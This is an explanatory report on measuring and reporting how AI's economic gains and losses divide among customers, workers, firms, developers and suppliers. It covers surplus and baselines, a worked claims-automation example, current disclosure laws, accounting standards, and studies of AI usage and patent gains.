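# Reporting who gains from AI: measures, duties and evidence

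## Who can gain from AI, and what a report could add

Distributional reporting means publishing figures that show how gains and losses divide among groups of people and firms, or filing such figures with an authority. For artificial intelligence (AI), these figures would cover everyone a system leaves better or worse off: the customers, staff and owners of the organisation that uses it, the company that built it, and people further away who supply its inputs or share its power grid. Governments require comparable figures on pay and corporate tax. They also require a good deal of information about AI safety, but almost none about who gains from AI.

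A developer is a firm that builds an AI model. A deployer is a firm or public body that uses one in its own work or products. Some companies, such as Google, are both.

### The groups on either side of a deployment

Customers can gain or lose from AI. In San José, California, AI tools that help buses reach green lights have cut riders' travel times by 20%, according to *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao, 2026), a brief for the advocacy group Economic Security Project. Chao also describes tenants who paid higher rents when corporate landlords used an algorithm from the software company RealPage to coordinate prices.

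AI can benefit workers who keep their jobs while others lose work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest improvement among less experienced agents. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators lost employment and earnings after ChatGPT and similar tools came out. Marciniak (2026) reviews both studies in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* and warns against assuming that higher productivity means higher pay.

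Deployers gain when AI lets them sell more or spend less. Marciniak cites Babina and colleagues, who found that US firms investing more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, though most of that growth went to the larger firms. As for developers and their investors, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 and that revenue at the leading developers grew at historically fast rates.

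Suppliers gain unequally from AI. Chip makers sell processors that age quickly, so data centre operators have to buy new ones to stay current. Most writers whose text was used to train the models have received nothing, as Sloane and Ernst point out in Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits*. Power companies gain a large new customer, but households on the same grid may face higher bills as a result. A study for Virginia's legislature estimated that the investment needed to meet future demand, driven mainly by data centres, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs. It also found that data centres were paying their full cost of service at the time.

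Governments gain by using AI, as San José did, and by collecting taxes, although Sloane and Ernst doubt that it is easy to tax revenue that firms deliberately base in low-tax places. Other countries may bear the burdens of services whose profits go elsewhere. In February 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre near Santiago, ruling that the environmental assessment had to account for climate change and the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced a new, air-cooled one.

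### Revenue, profit and surplus

A company's accounts show its revenue and profit, but neither measures the total gain from its product. For a single purchase, let *v* be what the product is worth to the buyer, *P* the price and *c* the cost of supplying it. The seller's revenue is *P* and its profit is *P* − *c*. The buyer's gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is *v* − *P*. Adding the buyer's surplus to the seller's profit gives the total surplus, *v* − *c*, which does not depend on the price.

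Suppose an AI subscription is worth $50 a month to a user, costs $12 to supply and sells for $20. The developer makes $8 and the user gains $30, for a total of $38. If the developer raises the price to $30 and the user stays, the developer makes $18 and the user gains $20, but the total is still $38. Similarly, a lower price makes the buyer better off but may save society nothing. For this reason, *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), an experiment with AI agents that choose between two sellers, uses a fuller version of these formulas and reports consumer surplus, profit and total surplus side by side.

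The difference matters because so many people use AI for free. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 US users whether they would give up all tools such as ChatGPT for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 for the month, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. The median was only about $11, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the estimate, put it at $183 billion in July 2026.

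Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion surplus with $14.2 billion, the estimated worldwide consumer revenue of four large developers in 2025, and conclude that consumers capture most of the gain. This is plausible, since innovators have historically kept a small share of what their inventions were worth, but the ratio of twelve to one is less certain than it looks. The revenue figure comes from a forecast, leaves out what businesses pay, and doesn't measure profit. The surplus figure depends on answers to a survey question and on a cap at $500, an offer that 12% of respondents refused. No developer could have calculated the surplus from its own accounts.

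Every surplus figure also needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the AI deployment. In the Stanford survey, the baseline is a month without any generative AI tool. A user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude and would probably lose much less, since there is some evidence in the survey that the average user finds these tools close substitutes. A developer could therefore report a very large or a rather small benefit from the same product, depending on whether it compares the product with no AI or with its nearest rival. In the call-centre study, agents who did not yet have the assistant provided a natural baseline. A firm that gives the tool to everyone on the same day has no such group and must estimate the baseline another way.

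### Why the first to receive a gain may not keep it

Economists use the word incidence for who ends up with a gain or a cost after prices and wages have adjusted. The San José bus riders save time today, but if faster buses make flats along the route more attractive, landlords can raise rents and collect part of the riders' gain, though they had nothing to do with the AI.

A firm's extra output can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, more profit or fewer jobs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names competition, ownership, taxation and collective bargaining among the forces that determine which of these happens. A call centre whose agents resolve 15% more issues an hour can handle the same volume with about 13% fewer hours of work. If it has to compete for contracts, clients will push its prices down and receive the saving, but with few rivals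 it can keep more of it.

A payment meant for one group can leave another worse off. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells AI-generated content and pays human creators for the work that trains its system. Because it pays for the data, the platform no longer needs to protect creators' sales to keep the data coming. It sells more AI content, at the highest price buyers will pay. Buyers who switch to AI content get no surplus, and those who stay with human creators pay more. Once AI serves the whole market, consumer surplus is zero, even though total surplus is higher than it would have been without the payment. The result depends on the platform being able to charge buyers the most they will pay, which it could not do if it had close competitors. Still, a report on that market that listed only the payments to creators would omit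 the people who lost.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that owners of AI-related capital and early adopters will take most of the gains at first, and that the gains will spread more widely later. Market power could delay or prevent that spread. If the prediction is right, a single early report would overstate the owners' lasting share, so tracking who gains requires a series of reports.

### Measuring, reporting, verifying and redistributing

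People debating how to share AI's gains often confuse four activities that require different skills and legal powers. Measuring means estimating a gain and how it is divided, as the Stanford researchers did without any developer's cooperation. Reporting means giving figures to someone outside the organisation, such as the public, a regulator or a union. Verifying means having someone other than the reporter check those figures against evidence. Redistributing means moving money, or access to AI, from one group to another.

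Each of these can happen without the others. A government can tax AI profits without knowing the consumer surplus, and a firm can publish a number that nobody checks. When an authority regularly collects figures, checks them and uses them in decisions, the activity is better called distributional monitoring.

Surplus is the hardest measure to verify. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* reports surplus figures that can be audited because the experiment set the value of each service. Outside an experiment, an auditor can compare revenue with invoices and headcount with payroll, but *v* exists only in the buyer's mind, and the baseline describes something that never happened. The auditor can check whether the firm followed a stated method, which is useful but doesn't confirm that the surplus figure is right.

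To redistribute the gains from AI, a government needs to measure more than developers' profits. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which a monopolist sells AI that replaces some workers and makes others more productive. Early in the transition, the monopolist's profits are too small to compensate the workers who lose, so the government also has to tax the workers who gain. A profit tax is enough by itself only once AI has become highly productive.

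### How a report can change conduct

Publishing a figure has an effect only if someone acts on it. One way this can happen is that investors, customers, staff or voters read the figures and press the firm to change. For that to work, the figures must be public, name the firm and allow comparison with others. The readers must also care about the figures and have some leverage over the firm. Many people are concerned about who gains from AI. Chao cites a 2025 poll in which 59% of Californians thought AI most likely benefits the wealthiest households and corporations. Leverage is less common. For example, a tenant cannot shop around if every large landlord nearby uses the same pricing software. Different readers may also push the firm in opposite directions. If the figures show that a firm kept the whole productivity gain, its staff may ask for a raise, while investors may buy more shares.

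A regulator can act on figures that the public never sees, but it needs staff who can interpret them and legal power over the conduct they describe. A fine for late filing makes firms file on time but does not change their prices or wages.

Managers may also learn something about their own firm, even if no outsider reads the report. In the call-centre study, the most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly. A manager who had seen only the 15% average would not know that, and might change who uses the tool after breaking the figure down by skill. Reporting can work this way when the firm did not already have the information, someone with the authority to respond sees it, and responding is in the firm's interest. It is unlikely to change a firm that already knows how much of the gain it keeps and is content with that share.

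The last route is a payment triggered when the figure reaches a set level. The windfall clause, a developer's advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profit, works this way. The payment does not depend on anyone being outraged, but it needs a definition of the figure that the payer cannot easily manipulate, a baseline fixed beforehand where the formula uses one, and a payer who has the money when the trigger is reached. It also gives the firm its strongest motive to report a low number. Equitable Growth notes that large technology companies routinely shift revenue and profits through low-tax countries, and a payment based on reported profit would encourage them to do the same.

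### What AI laws make developers report now

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, since August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, training data, computing power and energy consumption. The list does not include prices, profits, jobs or benefits to users.

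Two of these duties concern suppliers. The public summary may help authors judge whether a developer used their work, and the energy figure is relevant to the costs a power grid bears, but neither puts a value on anyone's gain or loss. A report on gains would need standard methods of calculation. Article 53 lets the Commission set such methods for computing power and energy use, so that developers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable", but these are physical quantities, which are far easier to standardise than surplus.

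The Act also places duties on deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system on them. The employer does not have to say how the system will affect pay or staffing. The rules for most high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a report with each new model, giving details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they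 manage catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of it. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about risks from internal use, and those summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly in money, as more than a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. It has no comparable measure of benefit, although the legislature's opening findings mention a wide range of benefits for Californians. The law uses revenue only to decide which developers count as large.

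New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California closely and adds two duties with some bearing on who gains from AI. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that large developers must identify certain beneficial owners and pay a share of a new oversight office's operating costs. The ownership filing is more relevant because it identifies people with a claim on the profits, but it does not include how much they receive. The payment does not rise with anyone's gain from AI. Fines of up to $3 million apply to missing or inaccurate reports. Laws that require employers to report AI's effect on jobs are closer to the subject, but they cover different firms and only one kind of loss.

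The state laws may not last. A draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and a presidential order already directs federal agencies to challenge those they consider too burdensome.

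## How to divide the gains from one deployment

To divide the gains from an AI deployment, an analyst compares what each group has with the AI to what it would have had without it. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, except that the analyst reports a result for each group as well as the total. Company accounts contain some of the necessary figures, but they don't show what would have happened without the AI, which can affect the answer more than anything in the accounts.

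### The calculation

Let *W*₁ be the position of the first group, in money, over a chosen period with the AI, and let *B*₁ be its position over the same period in the baseline. With *n* groups, the total gain *G* is the sum of each group's change from the baseline:

*G* = (*W*₁ − *B*₁) + (*W*₂ − *B*₂) + … + (*W*ₙ − *B*ₙ)

A loss counts as a negative change. If the analyst leaves out a group that loses, the total comes out too high. The work has five steps:

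1. Set the baseline for the period.
2. List the flows, meaning every payment that the deployment changes, who makes it and who receives it. Effects that involve no payment, such as time saved, belong on the list too.
3. Put a value on the effects that have no price.
4. Cancel the transfers, meaning payments from one group to another, which change the split but not the total.
5. Add up the flows for each group, and then across groups.

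### An insurer that automates claims handling

A hypothetical insurer starts using AI to process claims. It cuts 40 posts that cost $60,000 a year each, which saves $2.4 million. It pays the developer a $0.8 million licence fee, and the developer spends $0.5 million on serving the insurer. The insurer lowers its premiums by $0.6 million in total and raises the pay of its remaining staff by $0.2 million. Customers spend less time on their claims, which is worth $1.0 million to them. Each displaced worker is $15,000 worse off that year. For now, the baseline is that without the AI, all 40 posts would have stayed and nothing else would have changed.

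The table lists the flows in millions of dollars, before tax.

| Flow | Customers | Insurer | Developer | Remaining staff | Displaced staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages for the 40 posts | | +2.4 | | | −2.4 | 0 |
| What displaced staff recover elsewhere | | | | | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Licence fee | | −0.8 | +0.8 | | | 0 |
| Cost of serving the insurer | | | −0.5 | | | −0.5 |
| Lower premiums | +0.6 | −0.6 | | | | 0 |
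| Higher pay | | −0.2 | | +0.2 | | 0 |
| Time saved on claims | +1.0 | | | | | +1.0 |
| Change from baseline | +1.6 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.3 |

Four of the seven flows are transfers and add nothing to the total. One of them is the wage saving, which is easy to mistake for a gain to society. The insurer saves $60,000 on each post, but a worker loses the same amount. The gain comes from the worker's new job, or from free time that they value. A worker who ends up $15,000 worse off has recovered $45,000 this way, which comes to $1.8 million for 40 people. Adding the customers' time and subtracting the developer's costs gives a total of $2.3 million. An analyst who instead added the wage saving, the developer's revenue and the customers' time would get $4.2 million, nearly twice as much.

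If part of the $1.8 million is unemployment benefit, taxpayers are paying for it, and the table needs a column for the government showing that loss. If the displaced staff take jobs that other applicants would have got, those applicants lose something too. The example assumes that neither happens.

The customers' time has no price, so the analyst has to choose one. Suppose customers make 50,000 claims a year and save an hour on each. At $20 an hour, the time saved is worth $1.0 million and the total gain from the deployment is $2.3 million. The total falls to $1.8 million at $10 an hour and rises to $2.8 million at $30. The Stanford survey of AI users needed no hourly rate because it asked people directly about a sum of money.

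The only cost in the developer's column is the cost of serving this insurer. The cost of training the model is rightly left out for a single deployment, because the developer would have trained the model whether or not this insurer bought a licence. But a total across thousands of deployments should subtract the training cost once. Otherwise it will show a large gain even if the developer has not recovered that cost.

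Taxes are also transfers. With a 25% tax on profits, the insurer would keep $0.6 million of its $0.8 million and the developer about $0.23 million of its $0.3 million. The government would collect roughly $0.28 million, and the total would stay at $2.3 million. A full account would also include the income tax the government gains from higher pay and loses on the displaced workers' wages.

The figures cover one year, and a longer period could give a different split. If all the displaced staff had found jobs as good as their old ones by the second year, their loss would disappear and that year's total would be $2.9 million. If they never found such jobs, the loss would recur every year. The developer and the insurer could also renegotiate the licence fee at any renewal.

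### What the baseline changes

Suppose that 20 of the 40 posts would have gone even without the AI, perhaps because fewer people were making claims. Everything else stays the same, including the premium cut, the pay rise and the time saved. The AI then saved only $1.2 million in wages. After paying for the licence, the lower premiums and the higher pay, the insurer lost $0.4 million by using it. The AI displaced 20 people instead of 40, so the loss to displaced staff is $0.3 million, and the total gain falls to $1.4 million.

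In the next table, the two columns on the right show what happens if the insurer does not cut its premiums. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Group | All 40 posts due to AI | 20 posts due to AI | 40 posts, premiums not cut | 20 posts, premiums not cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Insurer | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
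| Remaining staff | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Displaced staff | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Total | +2.3 | +1.4 | +2.3 | +1.4 |

Everything observable is the same in the first two columns, including who left, which invoices went out and what premiums came in. The insurer clearly gains in one column and loses in the other only because the columns make different assumptions about a hypothetical year.

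If *n* is the number of posts the AI cut, the gain in millions is 0.06*n* − 1.6 for the insurer and 0.045*n* + 0.5 in total. The insurer comes out ahead only if the AI accounts for at least 27 of the 40 lost posts. The total is positive even if the AI cut no posts, because the time customers save is worth more than the system costs to run. A reader who doubts the baseline can still be fairly confident that the deployment did some good overall, but not that the insurer profited.

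Keeping premiums where they were moves $0.6 million from customers to the insurer and leaves the total unchanged. The customers' share of the total drops from 70% to 43%, and the insurer's rises from 35% to 61%. The winning groups' shares add up to more than 100% because one group loses, which is a good reason to give amounts as well as percentages. These figures assume that the insurer has the same customers either way. In practice, lower premiums would attract some people who had not thought the policy worth buying, and their small gains would raise the total slightly.

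The baseline also matters for transfers. If competition would have forced the insurer to make half the premium cut anyway, the customers' gain from the AI is $0.3 million smaller and the insurer's is $0.3 million larger. With 20 posts due to the AI, this reduces the insurer's loss to $0.1 million, but the total is still $1.4 million.

### Deciding how much the AI caused

Attribution means deciding how much of an observed change the AI caused. The insurer can do this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that had the AI with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose the insurer has two similar claims centres with 200 posts each and gives the AI only to the first. A year later, the first centre has 160 posts and the second has 180. Since the second centre lost 20 posts without the AI, the analyst attributes only 20 of the first centre's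 40 lost posts to the AI.

The comparison works only if the two centres would otherwise have changed alike and the AI in one has no effect on the other. The second condition often fails inside a single company. If the insurer sent claims from the second centre to the first because the AI could handle them, the AI also caused job losses at the second. In the extreme case, the AI caused the loss of all 60 posts, but the comparison would still attribute only 20 to it.

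Many firms change other things when they introduce AI. Suppose an insurer introduced AI and reorganised its claims department, and the two changes together removed 40 posts, though either alone would have removed only 10. If the insurer would have reorganised anyway, the AI's effect is 40 minus 10, or 30 posts. If it reorganised only because it had bought the AI, the effect is all 40. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, credits each cause with its average added effect across every order in which the causes could arrive. The AI removes 10 posts if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets credit for 20. The rule treats both causes equally and always gives an answer, but it is a convention for sharing credit and does not estimate what would have happened.

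The baseline also depends on what competitors do. If rival insurers are adopting AI, an insurer that refuses it may lose customers and have to cut jobs. In that case, an insurer that adopts AI gains more than the table suggests, because it avoids those losses. Its customers gain less, because they could have moved to a cheaper rival. The rivals lose by failing to win those customers, and a study of a single firm will usually miss that loss.

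A firm may also prefer different baselines for different readers. It could tell investors that the AI removed 40 posts and tell a labour ministry that half of them would have gone anyway. Staffing plans and budgets from before the purchase are useful evidence because the people who wrote them did not yet know which answer would suit the firm. Where such evidence is weak, it is honest to report a range, which for the insurer would run from a loss of $0.4 million to a gain of $0.8 million.

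### Accounting formats that show a split

Companies already have two formats for showing how they divide their money. One, the value added statement, starts with a firm's revenue and subtracts what the firm buys from others. It then shows how the remainder, called value added, is split among staff, lenders, owners, the state and reinvestment. Brazil requires listed companies to publish this statement.

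The other format comes from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards for sustainability reports. In disclosure 201-1 of its economic performance standard, GRI (2016) asks an organisation to report its "direct economic value generated and distributed". The value generated is its revenue. The value distributed consists of operating costs, employee wages and benefits, payments to providers of capital, payments to governments and community investments. The remainder is "economic value retained". Unlike a value added statement, this format counts payments to suppliers as part of what the firm distributes.

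Companies that report under GRI's standards account for 62% of global market capitalisation, according to Eco News' *GRI is top choice for sustainability reporting worldwide* (2026). Not all of them publish the split, because an organisation has to report disclosure 201-1 only if it decides that economic performance is a material topic for it, and even then it may omit figures if it gives a reason, such as confidentiality.

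Both formats have an advantage over the calculation above because they use figures from a firm's accounting records, which an auditor can check. A value added statement for the insurer shows the drawback. Suppose the insurer had $40 million of revenue after paying claims in the year before it deployed the AI, and that nothing else changed. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Line | Year before | Year with AI | Change |
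|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after claims | 40.0 | 39.4 | −0.6 |
| Bought from other firms | 10.0 | 10.8 | +0.8 |
| Value added | 30.0 | 28.6 | −1.4 |
| Staff | 20.0 | 17.8 | −2.2 |
| Lenders | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Owners, taxes and reinvestment | 9.0 | 9.8 | +0.8 |

The insurer's value added fell by $1.4 million because it charged customers less and bought more from a supplier, even though the deployment made people $2.3 million better off in total that year. If it had not cut premiums, it would have reported $0.6 million more value added, but the total gain would have been the same. Cutting premiums also reduces the "economic value generated" that the insurer reports under disclosure 201-1.

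Neither format shows customers' gains or displaced staff's losses separately. The premium cut appears only as lower revenue, and the time customers saved is not recorded. The staff line combines a $2.4 million fall in wages with a $0.2 million rise, so readers cannot tell that one group lost its jobs and another got more pay, or that those who left recovered most of their income elsewhere. GRI's standard makes this worse by counting redundancy pay as an employee benefit. If the insurer gave each of the 40 laid-off workers $10,000, the payments would add $0.4 million to its reported wages and benefits.

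Anyone who compares this year's statement with last year's is using last year as the baseline, usually without meaning to. The statement would look the same if 20 of the posts had been going to disappear anyway. Both formats also cover a whole organisation, although GRI asks for separate figures by country, region or market where these are significant. In a large company, the effect of one AI system would be hidden among hundreds of other changes.

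GRI is rewriting the disclosure. Its exposure draft (GRI, 2025) replaces "economic value" with "monetary flows" because organisations interpreted the older term inconsistently. The draft follows the value added statement more closely because it defines the flows generated as revenue minus operating inputs. It then divides them among employees and other workers, environmental protection, lenders, governments, local communities, shareholders and the organisation itself. Public comments closed in December 2025, according to GRI's *Update Implementation Projects 2026* (2026), and GRI's *Schedule of Standards projects* set the standards board's approval for November 2026. The new standard will be called "Monetary Flows", according to GRI's *Achieving transparency on business value creation* (2025).

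The new name is more accurate because the figures measure payments, not gains. Under the draft, organisations would also give more detail. They would break down payments to employees by gender, age group, region and job category, which would help to show who received a pay rise. They would break down revenue by customer type and region, but this would not show how much customers gained. They would also have to describe how they ensure that their financial decisions do not harm people, and the guidance mentions costs that a firm passes on to others. An employer could discuss displaced staff under that heading, but the draft does not require a figure for their losses.

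The draft counts research and development spending as money retained by the organisation. An AI developer that classed a training run as research could therefore report as "retained" a large sum that it had paid to chip makers and cloud providers. The draft's formula for payments to shareholders includes dividends and interest on overdue dividends. It leaves out rises in the share price and share buybacks, although the draft elsewhere mentions buybacks as a way of distributing money to shareholders. Investors in a fast-growing developer could become much richer while reported payments to shareholders were zero.

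### How much innovators keep

The insurer's figures are invented, so they don't show how large each group's share usually is. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the innovators' share for the US economy as a whole. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) defines Schumpeterian profits as the profits firms make when they manage to keep the returns from their innovations. They are named after Joseph Schumpeter, who saw such profits as the reward that drives innovation.

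An innovation lowers the cost of producing something. If firms keep the saving, their profits rise, and if competition forces them to pass it on, prices fall. The method estimates how much of the saving firms kept by comparing productivity growth with profits. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), an earlier version of the study, applies this method to US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and estimates that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. The 2005 version adds estimates for major industries and again finds that the innovators' share was minuscule.

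The share is only 2.2% because innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and their extra profit then shrank by around 20% a year as others caught up. If an innovation is worth the same amount to society every year, the innovator's share of its whole value is *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*). Here *a* is the innovator's initial share, *d* is the yearly rate at which the extra profit fades, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes future money count for less. With a discount rate of 9%, for example, the share is 0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2%.

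In the insurer example, the developer gets $0.3 million of the $2.3 million gain, or 13%. This covers only the first year, so it may still be consistent with Nordhaus's estimate. If the developer's profit also faded by 20% a year while the total gain stayed the same, its share over the whole period would be about 4%. The innovator's share also depends on who counts as the innovator. If the insurer does too, because it worked out how to use AI for claims, the innovators' first-year share is 48%.

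AI developers may keep more or less than 2.2%. The figure is an average over half a century and almost every industry, including many in which imitation was easy. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, which could make their profits last longer. If profits faded by only 5% a year, the formula would give a share of 4.5%, about double. But rivals have often matched a new model within months, which would make profits fade faster. Nordhaus's estimate also doesn't show how everyone else divides the remaining 98%, including customers who pay less and workers whose trade disappears.

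### Which workers share in a gain

Kline, Petkova and colleagues, in *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), measured how firms divide a gain between owners and workers. They linked the US patent applications of 9,732 first-time applicant firms to the tax records of the firms and their workers. They then compared firms whose applications the patent office initially accepted with firms in the same area of technology that applied in the same year but were initially rejected. The two groups had followed similar trends before the decision, and it was hard to predict the decision from a firm's characteristics.

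Most patents are worth little, so the researchers predicted each one's value from information available when the application was filed and focused on the top fifth. They defined surplus as the firm's wage bill plus its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. When the patent office allowed a valuable application, surplus rose by about $12,400 per worker per year and average pay by about $3,700. Workers therefore received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus (90% confidence interval: 10 to 57 cents), and the rest went mainly to the owners. Patents with a low predicted value had no detectable effect on profit or pay, as expected if the method was sound.

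The choice of baseline also affected this result. When the researchers measured how pay moved with surplus without using the patent decisions, the workers' share was 16 cents, compared with 29 cents in the study's main estimate. This difference could be due to chance. Still, someone who had only the firms' accounts could have put the workers' share at about half the main estimate.

The average of $3,700 hides large differences between workers:

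- Staff who were already at the firm when it applied, and who stayed, earned about $7,800 more a year. They received roughly 61 cents of each dollar of surplus per worker. New hires gained nothing detectable.
- Men's pay rose by about $5,900, while women's pay showed no clear change. Among those who stayed, women's pay may have risen by around $2,700, but men gained about three times as much.
- Inventors earned about $16,900 more, and everyone else about $2,200.
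- The best-paid quarter of each firm's workers gained about $8,100 on average, and the other three quarters gained nothing detectable. The rise in company officers' pay was large enough to account for the whole increase in average pay.

A firm in this study could truthfully have reported that its average pay rose by several thousand dollars after the patent, although most of its workers got no rise. A breakdown by pay level and length of service would have shown this.

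Kline and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard each worker is to replace. Experienced staff at an innovative firm know things that a new hire would take a long time to learn. The researchers estimate that replacing an experienced worker costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, so the firm pays experienced staff more to keep them. The groups whose pay rose most also became more likely to stay, which supports this explanation.

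An AI deployment could leave experienced staff with a smaller share of the gain than a patent does. A patent gives a firm a protected product and a reason to expand, and the firms with valuable patents grew by about 22% after a favourable decision, whereas the insurer in the example shrinks. AI may also make experienced staff easier to replace. In the call-centre study, the assistant helped the least experienced agents most, which narrows the gap between them and veterans. If replaceability determines who shares in a gain, veterans at such a firm would have less bargaining power, and their share could be well below 61 cents. The staff who know how to run the AI might become the hardest to replace instead.

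The firms in the sample were also small, with revenue below $100 million and a median of 17 employees when they applied. A large bank or retailer may set pay differently. The study also divides surplus only between owners and workers, leaving out customers, who may pay more because the patent keeps competitors away. In the insurer example, the same approach would count $0.8 million for the insurer and $0.2 million for the remaining staff, so workers would appear to receive 20% of the gain. That share is within the range the study found for patents, but workers as a whole lost $0.4 million once the displaced staff are included.

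## Data that already show who gains from AI

No published source gives a gain or loss for every group the way the insurer's table did. Developers record what people do with their models, and statistical agencies and pollsters count who has adopted them. Payroll companies have data on hiring and wages. A few economists have asked users what the tools are worth to them. Company and national accounts record income and spending, but they don't separate AI from everything else.

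### Why use is not gain

Most published figures on AI measure use, and readers often take them as measures of benefit. A usage log records that someone sent a request, but not what the answer was worth to them or what they would have done without AI. Suppose a shop owner and a cook each spend an hour a week with a free chatbot. The shop owner uses it for accounts that a bookkeeper would otherwise have charged $100 to do, and the cook uses it to find recipes that a search engine would also have found. The shop owner gains most of the $100 and the cook gains almost nothing, but the log shows the same usage for both and omits the bookkeeper, who loses the work.

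Users may also fail to keep what they gain. If AI doubles a freelance translator's speed and clients respond by halving the rate per page, the clients get the gain, even though the translator may be using AI more. And if every applicant for a job uses AI to polish a cover letter, AI use is high but nobody's chances have improved.

Many of the people AI affects never use it themselves. Counts of users would miss the bus riders in San José and the tenants whose landlords set rents with an algorithm. Usage data are still useful, because people who can't get a tool can't get its direct benefits, and because the tasks people use it for suggest where to look for gains and losses.

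### Developers' usage data

The most detailed public record of AI use is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by the developer of the Claude models. Claude labels conversations by purpose, work task and type of output, and Anthropic publishes only totals, so readers do not see what anyone wrote. Earlier editions drew on a single week, but Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses conversations sampled every day. The data cover chat, an office agent called Cowork, and the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. About 35% of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends. Any gains from these personal conversations will not appear in wages or firms' productivity.

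The index also compares countries by dividing each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 2% of the use and 1% of the working-age people scores 2. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 found that people in low-scoring countries were more likely to hand over whole tasks, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. The score shows where Claude's users are, which is a poor guide to where the money goes. When someone in India buys a subscription, their use counts as Indian, but the payment goes to a company in California. A country whose people prefer a Chinese model would also score low, even if they used just as much AI.

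Anthropic separates automated use from use that assists the person. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further input, or only sends back corrections. In September 2025 Anthropic put the automated share at 77% of business use through the API and about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its consumer service. The share of conversations in which users simply gave Claude an instruction rose from 27% to 39% over eight months, according to Briefly's news summary *Anthropic Economic Index*.

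The labels "automation" and "assistance" don't show whether the employer or the worker gains. A self-employed translator who hands a document to Claude keeps the time saved, whereas an agency that does the same through the API may need fewer translators. Anthropic would classify both uses as automated. The automated share of use also depends on the product. In the June data, a typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If bloggers moved from chat or Cowork to Claude Code, the automated share would rise even if the same people benefited by the same amount.

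The June report also compares computing with wages, matching each work conversation to the occupation that normally performs the task. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as those matched to the worst-paid third. Tokens are closer to the cost of supply, *c* in the earlier formula, than to what the user gets, though Anthropic presents this result as evidence that cost tracks the value of the work. The wage is also that of the matched occupation, which may not be the user's. For example, a tenant who asks Claude to check a lease may count towards lawyers' work. There are large exceptions to the pattern too. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

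In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users about what they get out of it and linked their answers to their usage. Among about 9,700 people with at least five sessions, 86% said AI had made them faster, 82% that it had widened the scope of their work and 69% that it had improved the quality. Only 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought, which is the one listed benefit that is clearly financial. The other benefits could go to an employer or a client.

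In a survey of Claude users, those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their future pay and chances of finding a job. They may be right about themselves, but the sample does not represent US workers. Of the respondents, 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. A survey of users also misses anyone who was not hired because a user with Claude now does the work. Respondents themselves saw a risk to others, and more than a third thought there was a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year.

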